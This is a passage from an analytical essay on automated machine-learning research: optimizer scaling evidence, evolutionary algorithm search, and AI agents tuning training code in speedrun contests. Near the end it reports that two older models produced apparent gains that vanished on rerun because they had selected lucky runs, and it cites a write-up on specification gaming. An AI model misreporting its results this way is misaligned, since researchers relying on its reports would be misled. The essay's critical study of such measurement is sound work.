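Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, blame much of the decline on settings that don't suit larger models. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at each step) to the size of the network, Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly vanished with the wrong adjustments. They note that a 2 percent difference in loss can be worth about 40 percent in compute, so a small tuning mistake could hide Muon's entire advantage or create a false one.

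The 2026 follow-up by Wen, Dang and colleagues, which shares several authors with the original comparison, partly supports this view. It replaces weight decay with a rule that keeps the size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon still gains only about 10 percent, but the modified version gains 20 to 30 percent, and more in longer training runs.

Larger tests are also evidence against the predicted reversal. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained at Nvidia with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token. Muon consistently beat AdamW, and it kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens per update, where AdamW got worse. Large batches let developers divide a run among more chips, so Muon may be more useful to them than the reduction in tokens suggests.

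Those savings don't always shorten training. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon learned more per step in image-type models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner because its steps were faster. In the speedrun, Muon's overhead was under 2 percent.

Improvements to Muon raise the same tuning problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a new weight-decay schedule for Muon and found that carefully tuning the old schedule removed about 90 percent of the reported gain at small scale. The remainder grew from 10 to 21 percent of the original gap as the number of active parameters rose eightfold. A small contest can therefore overstate the value of one method and understate that of another. For Muon itself, a 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain in training tokens seems the best-supported range at around a billion parameters, and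 there is no good evidence that this gain grows with compute as the transformer's did.

### Why a fixed target favors small steps

An entry counts only if it beats the current record immediately. This makes replacing a component harder than adding one, because the replacement has to beat a version that others have tuned for months. *modded nanoGPT WR* describes how three students at Yale learned this in May 2026. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, including new optimizers, activation functions and schedules, and most made the results worse.

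Their one success was an addition to attention. The output y of an attention head partly repeats the current token's own value vector, which the network already has through its residual connections. A published method subtracts that part. At full strength it narrowly missed the target loss, so the students let each head learn its own strength α:

y ← y − tanh(α)(y·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is the value vector scaled to length 1. Each α starts at zero, so the modified model begins exactly like the old one. With these 36 extra numbers, the students cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps and saved about 0.6 seconds.

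The short runs also exclude methods that need time to work. Several of the optimizers the students tried use slow averages of past gradients, one of them over tens of thousands of steps. Using shorter text early in training made each step faster, but recompiling the software at each change of length took more time than this saved.

As entrants shorten the training run, methods whose gains grow with compute become less likely to set a record. By the usual 6ND formula, the baseline used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train on 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, entrants needed only 0.73 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

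The rules exclude progress from better training text, which was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment, and from changes to the tokenizer. In January 2025, a run with a more efficient tokenizer took 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time, but it didn't qualify.

The contest is also weak evidence about how much search each improvement takes, because its table lists only successes. METR warns that people and AI agents may have tried many other ideas that failed and went unrecorded. The students report that about a third of their ideas failed in a single run. The rest typically needed eight runs each, because the loss varied by about 0.0014 between identical runs, which made smaller improvements hard to distinguish from chance. With that much noise, testing whether a 1 percent improvement is real takes repeated experiments.

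## Programs that search for learning algorithms

Entrants in the speedrun think of a change, test it and keep it if training gets faster. Researchers were automating this loop years before language models could write useful code. An automated search needs a space of candidates, a way to propose new ones, a score for each, and a rule for choosing which ones to build on.

Several of the searches below use regularized evolution, which starts with a population of up to about a thousand programs. The computer picks a few at random, copies the one with the best score and makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction or altering a number. It then adds the changed copy to the population and removes the oldest program, whatever its score. Scores rise over many thousands of these cycles.

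People choose the search space and how candidates are scored, so a search may succeed mainly because they chose well. One test is to pick candidates at random from the same space. If these do about as well as the ones the search found, the success is due mostly to the space.

### Architecture search and its random baseline

Neural architecture search looks for good network designs. The first systems trained every candidate in full and needed thousands of GPU days (days of work by one graphics chip). By 2018, newer methods had cut this to a few GPU days. ENAS trained a network to generate designs, and DARTS made the choice between designs continuous so that it could use gradients to solve it.

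Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared these methods with random choice. One of their tests used DARTS's space of small recurrent networks for predicting text. Each candidate has eight nodes. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on up to eight, and each node applies one of four simple functions. That allows

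8! × 4⁸ ≈ 2.6 billion

designs. The number sounds large, but every design is a recurrent cell of the same size made from the same four functions. No search of this space could have found the transformer.

They tried two kinds of random search. The first briefly trained over 300 random designs, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this. The second trained a single set of weights shared by all the designs, then used those weights to score 2,000 random designs. The table gives each method's perplexity. A perplexity of 56 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words.

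| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Search cost |
|---|---|---|
| An early system by Zoph and Le | 64.0 | 10,000 CPU days |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 0.5 GPU days for one trial |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 GPU days |
| Random, stopping weak designs early | 56.4 | 2 GPU days |
| Random, with shared weights | 55.5 | 1.25 GPU days |
| Best human design | 54.4 | none given |

Random search with shared weights beat both specialized methods, but when Li and Talwalkar repeated it with different random seeds, its score was 1.0 worse, at 56.5. That difference is larger than any gap among the four newer methods in the table, so their ranking means little. Random search had looked much worse in earlier papers because they let it try only one to eight designs on this task. The best human design included a component from outside the search space that would probably have improved the searched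 designs too.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to leave as little as possible to human choice. They searched over whole learning algorithms, written as programs with three functions that set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. The programs are built from 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding vectors or taking a sine. The researchers excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts from these operations, and they started the evolutionary search from empty programs.

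Good programs are rare in such a space. On the simple task of fitting a linear relation, about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard method, even after the researchers had fixed the program's length and removed unnecessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task. On nonlinear tasks, random search found no good programs. The search method therefore mattered here, unlike in architecture search, where experts had filled the space with good designs.

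In the best-known result, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight in a network should change. The researchers generated data with small "teacher" networks and searched for programs that could reproduce their outputs. With a single teacher, the winning program had the teacher's weights written into its code. With as many as 100 teachers, writing in the weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned its weights by gradient descent. But for this experiment the researchers supplied only the operations that such a network needs, including a step function, which is the derivative of the network's activation function.

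A second experiment gave the search less help, allowing it nearly the full list of operations. The task was to tell two kinds of small image apart. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores, each testing thousands of tiny programs a second. At that speed, it would test around 10 trillion programs in five days. The best program classified 84.1 percent of test images correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for a two-layer network that Real and colleagues tuned with the same total compute. The program added noise to its inputs, normalized its gradients and combined the weights from different points in training, all techniques that researchers already knew.

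This is good evidence that search can reach known ideas without starting from them. It is weaker evidence about progress at the frontier, because a two-layer network is easy to beat. The programs handled one example at a time, so the search couldn't have found batch normalization, which works on groups of examples. The programs also couldn't express convolution, a basic tool of image recognition. The redescription objection applies again to AutoML-Zero, because if combining operations from high-school arithmetic counts as recombination, then every algorithm is a recombination, including backpropagation.

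The task also affected which algorithms the searches found. When training runs were short, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

### Primer and Lion

Later searches got more useful results by starting from the best human design. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a better transformer among programs made from basic TensorFlow operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. The starting population was filled with copies of the transformer, and the search scored each model by the error it reached on a fixed training budget. It tested about 25,000 candidates at an average of 1.1 hours each, or about 27,500 hours in total on Google's TPUv2 chips.

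Most of the gain came from two changes. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. The other adds a small convolution after each projection in attention, so that each token's query, key and value also draw on the two tokens before it. Squared ReLU is a special case of an existing activation function called ReGLU, and other researchers had already put similar convolutions in transformers, though not in that position. The evolved design also included changes that helped only small models, one that usually did harm, and some that did nothing, such as multiplying values by −1.12. Using ablation, So and colleagues identified the useful changes.

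Primer's headline result is a 4.2-fold reduction in training compute compared with the original T5, a Google language model, at about 540 million parameters. Published improvements to T5 gave much of this reduction without the search. The original T5 took 15,700 chip-hours to reach its final quality, while a T5 with a few of these improvements matched it in 4,600 and Primer in 3,800. Primer's advantage over known techniques was therefore only about 1.2-fold at this quality, though it was 2-fold at the best quality the improved T5 could reach.

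David So and colleagues report that Primer's savings grow with compute. This happens when the model size stays fixed, because the baseline improves more and more slowly. They warn that anyone could inflate such a comparison by training the baseline for too long. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the scaling lines for Primer and the transformer were roughly parallel, which means the compute-equivalent gain was roughly constant. The growth in savings is therefore mostly not scale dependence in the sense used for the transformer and the LSTM.

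Squared ReLU has had a life outside Google. It was the newer activation function in one of the speedrun's largest early records.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar search for optimizers in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They started from AdamW. Programs could use 45 mathematical functions and store two extra numbers for each parameter, as AdamW does. Starting from a good design was important, since the best of 2 million random programs was far worse than AdamW. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days, and the whole project took about 3,000 TPUv2 days.

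The resulting optimizer, Lion, keeps a running average m of past gradients. Given a new gradient g, it updates each weight w as follows:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradients. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one number per parameter instead of two.

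Lion is close to AdamW, the optimizer the search started from. AdamW divides m by the square root of an average of squared gradients. The program that the search found divided m by the square root of m², which gives the sign of m. Chen and colleagues noticed this, removed several other steps that made no difference, and wrote the short version above. An older optimizer, signSGD, had already used signs, so Lion was new mainly in how it tracks and uses m.

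The size of the gain depends on the task. Lion reduced pretraining compute up to 5-fold for image classifiers, 2.3-fold for an image generator and up to 2-fold for language models on small datasets. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on a much larger dataset, they found no difference in perplexity between Lion and the optimizer Adafactor, and Lion scored only slightly better on other tests. Google has deployed Lion in a model that predicts clicks on search ads.

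The results were uneven partly because the search scored candidates on tasks that took under 20 minutes on one chip, while the target tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large. In about half of 50 searches, programs soon began to improve on the small task while getting worse on a larger one. Chen and colleagues addressed this by testing promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that also produced an optimizer with sign-based updates, but one that kept some parts of Adam. This optimizer discounts old gradients faster than Adam does, perhaps only because that suits the 500-step training runs used to score it.

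### Letting a language model propose the changes

Most random edits to a program break it. A language model can propose edits that are more likely to produce a program that runs, and it can draw on techniques from its training data. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used a model to rewrite short functions and kept the versions with higher scores. Even so, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026), one of FunSearch's mathematical results took 2 million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing.

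Its successor AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can edit whole codebases. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates. The system samples earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, and language models write modified versions. The evaluator scores these, and the system adds the best correct ones to the database. The system balances scores against differences such as program length to keep the database from filling with near-copies. A fast Gemini model generates many ideas, and a stronger one generates fewer but better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

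AlphaEvolve's documented contribution to AI training at Google is small. According to Google Cloud, it made one kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip, 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. On the same page, Google Cloud also credits AlphaEvolve with a better way to schedule jobs in data centers, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average.

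Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, also lists a circuit for the company's next generation of AI chips and reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving its quality. That gain is much larger than the 1 percent for Gemini, but Google had presumably already optimized Gemini's training heavily, and Klarna's starting point is unknown. The review doesn't report how much compute any of these searches used, so their gains can't be weighed against it.

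Most of the improvements at Google are systems work, and the compute needed to test candidates is a likely reason. A computer can time a kernel without training a model, but scoring a new optimizer or architecture requires a training run. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's total evaluation time grows in proportion to the number of language-model calls. FunSearch's 2 million programs cost less than a tenth of a cent each. At Primer's 1.1 chip-hours per candidate, 2 million candidates would take 2.2 million chip-hours, 80 times Primer's whole search.

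Better proposals could reduce the number of candidates needed. *The Little Scientist* describes an agent that predicts why a change should help, then studies which cases got better or worse. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model. FunSearch used about a thousand times as many, but on a different problem, so the ratio is a poor measure of the method's advantage. The agent also has to make its attempts one after another, while an evolutionary search can run thousands at once.

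### What these searches actually change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems of this kind on mathematical and programming problems. They used a language model to label every edit and checked a sample by hand. The most common edit was tuning a number. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of improving the score. Edits that added an outside software library, a simple form of recombination, had 3.58 times the odds, but there were only 104 and the labels for this category were unreliable.

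Much of the later progress in the mathematical runs was ordinary tuning. The researchers took programs from the middle of the runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best result. About 30 percent of the lines the searches added were also identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

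The random baseline has also been competitive here. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method the same model family and $20 per problem. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The third showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

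AlphaEvolve was far ahead on one problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It reached 593, while none of the $20 searches passed 438. It probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its lead doesn't show that its selection rule was better. More search can also make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), on another open system, reports that three commercial models beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem. A small open model fell short of that result on the same budget but beat it with a longer search.

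### Learning the rule itself

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, searches for a learning rule by training a neural network instead of writing programs. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. In DiscoRL, a second network replaces this rule. It receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers trained this network by gradient descent so that agents learning from it would earn more reward.

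A rule learned from 57 Atari games outperformed leading human-designed methods on those games, including DeepMind's own MuZero, and also worked well on games not used in the search. The agents made some predictions whose meaning nobody had fixed in advance, which allowed the search to find something new. The researchers found that the learned rule used later predictions to improve earlier ones, a long-standing technique called bootstrapping. This is an improvement in training game-playing agents, and it doesn't establish a gain in training language models. People still chose the games, the reward and the form of the rule.

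### The case for open-ended search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that a fixed goal can prevent discovery, because the steps leading to an ambitious invention often look nothing like it. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for other purposes long before anyone built a computer from them, and a search that rewarded progress towards computers would not have rewarded them. Another of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley was not trying to make a car when he bred a picture of one from an image that looked like an alien's face.

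Their alternative, novelty search, scores a candidate by how different its behaviour is from that of earlier candidates. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in two mazes. One search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, and the other rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Walls blocked the direct route, so rewarding closeness kept favouring robots that finished in dead ends near the exit.

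But people had decided that "new" meant a different final position. A closed maze has only so many positions, so a search that keeps finding new ones will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely succeeded, because the robot could find endless new positions outside. The space of possible learning algorithms is much more like the open maze.

Jeff Clune extended the argument to AI as a whole in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He proposed that systems should learn their architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. Learned environments are the most distinctive part because they would supply new problems as the learners improve, much as natural evolution does. Clune suggested that this approach could be a faster route to general AI than having people find and combine every component.

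The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a system in which a coding agent edits its own code and each new version is tested on programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, and later changes can start from any of them, including those that scored poorly. Over 80 rounds, the score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system did worse without the archive or without self-modification, which supports the claim that weak versions can lead to better ones. It improved the tools and instructions around the language model but did not change the model or how it was trained.

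Gideoni and colleagues call this kind of open-endedness "confined", because the systems can't change the parts of the setup that matter most. They support this with an experiment on a mathematical bound, which AlphaEvolve and all their own methods had lowered from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem by hand so that a program could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes the same dependence on human choices in practice. Experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

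Defenders of open-ended search can reply that these choices could also be automated, since a system that writes code can in principle write any program, including a new evaluator or a new statement of the problem. But the system would still need some way to tell a better problem from an easier one, and a larger space is harder to search. In Primer's search space, 78 percent of random programs the same length as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training.

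## AI agents that improve training code

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a fixed program chooses which earlier code to show the language model and which results to keep. An AI agent does more of the work itself. It plans a change, edits the code, runs the experiment, reads the logs and decides what to try next, with little human help. In 2025, agents did this work poorly even when it required no new ideas. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the best reasoning models of the time struggled to re-implement known records from the nanoGPT speedrun, even with detailed hints.

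In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple setup in which an agent improves the training code of a small version of nanochat. *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU* describes how the agent edits a single file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and then trains the model for five minutes. It measures the validation error in bits per byte, which works like validation loss but stays comparable if the tokenizer changes. The agent keeps the change if the error fell, and otherwise undoes it and tries another.

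Karpathy reported that about 20 of roughly 700 attempted changes helped. Together they cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2 by 11 percent, or about 0.6 percent per change. Much of this was routine tuning. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also credits Karpathy's search with two architecture changes, smear and backout, but speedrun entrants had already used both.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning over ideas

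In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes in plain language and built a system that turned each proposal into code and ran it. They compared two ways of learning from the results.

In evolutionary search, the model stays the same, and each new prompt contains earlier ideas and their scores. Depending on the prompt, the model tries either to combine the strengths of ideas that beat the baseline into new variants or to propose ideas unlike the earlier ones. At first, half the prompts are for variants, and that share then rises. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards for training the model that proposes the ideas.

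Ten rounds of evolutionary search, with 50 or 80 ideas in each, gave these results:

| Task | Baseline | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small GPT-2 to the speedrun's target loss | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |
| Train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human results are the speedrun record as of December 2025 and the best student entry in a Stanford course that set the same math task. Students had competed on the math task for the length of an assignment, while entrants had been improving the speedrun record for a year and a half, so how the agents compared with people depended on how much work people had already done.

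The largest gain in the study came from the winning math recipe, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 developed from DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. Sonnet improved training by removing two of the parts GRPO inherited from PPO, one that reweights old samples and one that limits the size of each update, and then tuning the settings. The result is close to REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline. REINFORCE dates from 1992 and is older than both of the removed parts.

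Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the ideas but not the best score. The model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning before each proposal became shorter. The reward probably caused this, because a simple change that reliably runs and helps a little gets a higher average reward than an ambitious one that usually fails. The best score matters more to a researcher, who needs only one proposal to succeed.

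In a three-round comparison using GPT-5, evolutionary search did better than asking for the same number of independent ideas. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over more rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon leveled off.

### Nine targets instead of one

An agent that keeps only changes that lower the loss will throw away a change that halves a model's memory use without lowering the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore rebuilt Karpathy's setup around nine targets. One is the size of the model. Five are the tokens, optimizer updates, time, arithmetic and memory that training takes. The other three are the memory the finished model holds for each request, the time it takes to generate text, and the time it takes to answer a long prompt.

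Each search minimizes one target j over possible programs p:

minimize Target_j(p), subject to L(p) < 1.05 and Resources_j(p) ≤ b_j

Here L is the validation error in bits per byte, and the b_j are limits on other resources. Most of the limits equal what the starting program uses, so an agent can't shrink the model by spending more compute on each token. The starting program trains a 50-million-parameter model for ten minutes on one chip. Each search gets 100 experiments, including any that crash after they start using the chip.

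Chen and colleagues compared seven search methods. Their own sequential search keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts the change if it improves the target. Their beam search keeps up to four programs. Four published systems are more elaborate. AutoScientists coordinates several agents, Arbor maintains a tree of hypotheses, GEAR evolves a population, and Heuresis keeps an archive of diverse solutions. These six methods all use a language model, either Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The seventh method, TPE, is a statistical procedure that can adjust only a fixed list of settings.

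Sequential search came second overall with both language models. AutoScientists came first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with Astra, where GEAR came first. Some of the elaborate systems did badly with Astra partly because they ran few experiments. AutoScientists ran an average of 30 of its 100 experiments, and Arbor ran an average of 15. Even so, complicated rules for choosing what to try next gave no dependable advantage, which resembles how well random baselines did in architecture search and code evolution.

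TPE's results give a rough idea of how much tuning alone can do. These figures come from the Opus 5 comparison:

| Target | Starting program | TPE | Sequential search | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 15.2 million | 13.2 million |
| Arithmetic per training token | 239 million FLOP | 100 million | 57 million | 52 million |
| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 5.9 GiB | 0.57 GiB | 0.37 GiB |
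| Training time | 600 s | 510 s | 210 s | 210 s |
| Training tokens | 399 million | 388 million | 152 million | 152 million |

On a logarithmic scale, TPE achieved about half of the best reduction in parameters and somewhat more than half of the best in arithmetic. It achieved only 15 percent of the best reduction in training time and 3 percent of the best in tokens. Better designs don't explain all of the remaining difference, because the agents could also tune settings missing from TPE's list.

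The largest gains are weak evidence of research ability. The starting program came from a setup that rewards low loss, so its memory use could be reduced a lot. With Opus 5, sequential search cut the memory kept for each request from 33,790 KiB to 1 KiB, or half a byte for each of the 2,048 tokens in the test. The resulting model passed the quality threshold, even though it can hardly be using most of the text.

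### Pooling the findings

The searches produced 32 distinct findings, 20 of which were improvements that a search had accepted. Chen and colleagues then tested whether findings from separate searches would work together. They gave an agent a library of these findings and a new goal of reaching the lowest possible error after an hour of training. The agent could select, combine, change or ignore anything in the library.

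The best design reached a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.675 for the starting program on the same training data. The new design does more arithmetic per token, so it is fairer to compare the two at equal compute, where the starting program reached 2.617. By Kaplan's scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.617 to 2.544 would take roughly 1.8 times the compute. This conversion is loose because the law assumes that the model grows with compute, and here the model's size was fixed.

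The gain took a good deal of search. None of the 56 valid designs in the first round beat the starting program. In the second round 44 of 56 did, and over all six rounds 203 of 305 did. The main steps, measured in bits per byte, were as follows:

| Design | Error |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.9295 |
| One shared table of extra token vectors, with the feed-forward layers resized | 0.9192 |
| Feed-forward width spread differently across the layers | 0.9139 |
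| Extra token vectors used only at selected layers | 0.9122 |
| The same design after more tuning | 0.91122 |
| Each feed-forward layer split into two independent halves | 0.91121 |

Sharing the table and resizing the layers accounted for more than half of the total gain. Chen and colleagues present the split into two halves as the final architectural step, but tuning the previous design had already given almost exactly the same error. They measured each design only once and caution against drawing conclusions from such a small difference.

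Some changes worked poorly together. Applying the same feed-forward layer twice, which adds computation but no parameters, raised the error to 0.9349, above that of the starting program. Other changes that had worked well alone no longer helped when combined. The ablations of the modern transformer had also shown that the effect of one part depends on the others.

So agents can recombine their own findings, but the experiment doesn't show how much the library helped. Measuring that would take a second search of equal size without the library, and Chen and colleagues report none. An agent that ran several hundred hour-long experiments from the starting program alone might have found a similar improvement.

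The winning programs from the original searches held up less well without further work. Chen and colleagues retrained six of them for 60 minutes instead of ten. At 30 minutes, one needed 43 percent fewer tokens than the starting program to reach the same quality, but by 60 minutes all six had fallen behind the starting program. The agents had set learning rates to decrease on a schedule that suited short runs. The search behind Lion had a similar problem.

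### Eighteen models on one optimizer problem

The search method mattered less in these experiments than one might expect. The choice of language model matters a lot, judging by *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) from Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models. It ran 153 attempts by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps. Each attempt had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted over a week. The agents started from a tuned Muon baseline that needs 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

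To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't choose. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Agent time | Gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
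| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

The final scores make the ranking at the top look more certain than it is. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, but two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. Fable 5 then ran for three times as long. Prime Intellect also started several runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so these scores are best cases. Still, the difference between the strongest and weakest models is much too large to be due to chance.

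Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, such as limits on the size of weights and updates, learning rates that stay high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The stronger models ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retested failed ideas when the recipe changed. After adding a component, they checked whether the older ones still helped and removed those that didn't. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one retest saved 31 steps.

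Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise in the loss that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent also measured the noise itself. In 42 runs the agent found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss much less than switching seeds does. It could then detect smaller differences between recipes with the same compute by comparing them on the same seed.

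The agents had to test even ideas that had good theory behind them. Kimi K3 calculated new coefficients for Muon's iteration that bring the singular values to within 0.1 percent of 1, much closer than the usual coefficients do. In training, the new ones gave a slightly higher loss, 3.2890 against 3.2868. The contest is good evidence for the search explanation, because the agents had similar ideas and their results depended mostly on how well they tested those ideas.

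### Agents against paid human effort

METR's expenditure horizon compares agents with people by cost. Let A(s) be the improvement an agent makes after spending s dollars, and H(s) the improvement people would make for the same money. The horizon is the amount s* at which

A(s*) = H(s*)

The agent achieves more for the money up to a certain level of spending, beyond which people do. Using that level as a measure assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can reach only some of the available gains.

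To estimate H for the main speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific entrants and used a language model to assess the work behind each record. It estimated about 16 hours of human work per 1 percent of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the March 2026 record.

Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which gives horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4 percent for the full $10,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their programs because the models had been selecting lucky runs.

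The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labor. If a 1 percent gain costs people only $1,000, the horizons fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The agents' spending was probably inflated too, because METR's setup encouraged them to run many experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of that spending. The finding that the gains were small is more reliable because it doesn't depend on wages.

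METR's tests from November 2026 cover a wider range of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, where a computer can check the result. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

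METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small trial of people working with agents, which none of these comparisons covers. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold advantage for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, and the trial had no group working without AI.

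### Known techniques, tuning and new ideas

Agents' small gains in METR's two best speedrun runs came from ten main changes, none of which is a new method. Five adjust the training schedule or the span of text that attention covers. Three apply familiar techniques, such as averaging recent weights or freezing part of the network near the end of training. Two fix or speed up the surrounding code.

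The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer thought the best was a faster way of loading training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps in its own logs. The maintainer rejected others as too brittle, including one that froze part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of the target.

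The same two models showed a similar pattern in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that most of the gains by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came from shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable started from a stronger program and improved it by changing the network's pooling and making the optimizer code faster.

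The findings in *Auto-Research Arena* go further beyond tuning. In one, the agent replaced eight separate transformer blocks with a single block that the model applies eight times, and let the model learn how strongly each pass should change the signal. Looped transformers already existed, and a June 2026 paper also rescales their updates, but according to the number of loops rather than separately for each pass. Chen and colleagues describe nine findings in detail and name closely related published work for each, though the mechanism often differs. Most of the nine would count as "adapted" in the terms METR used for human speedrun records.

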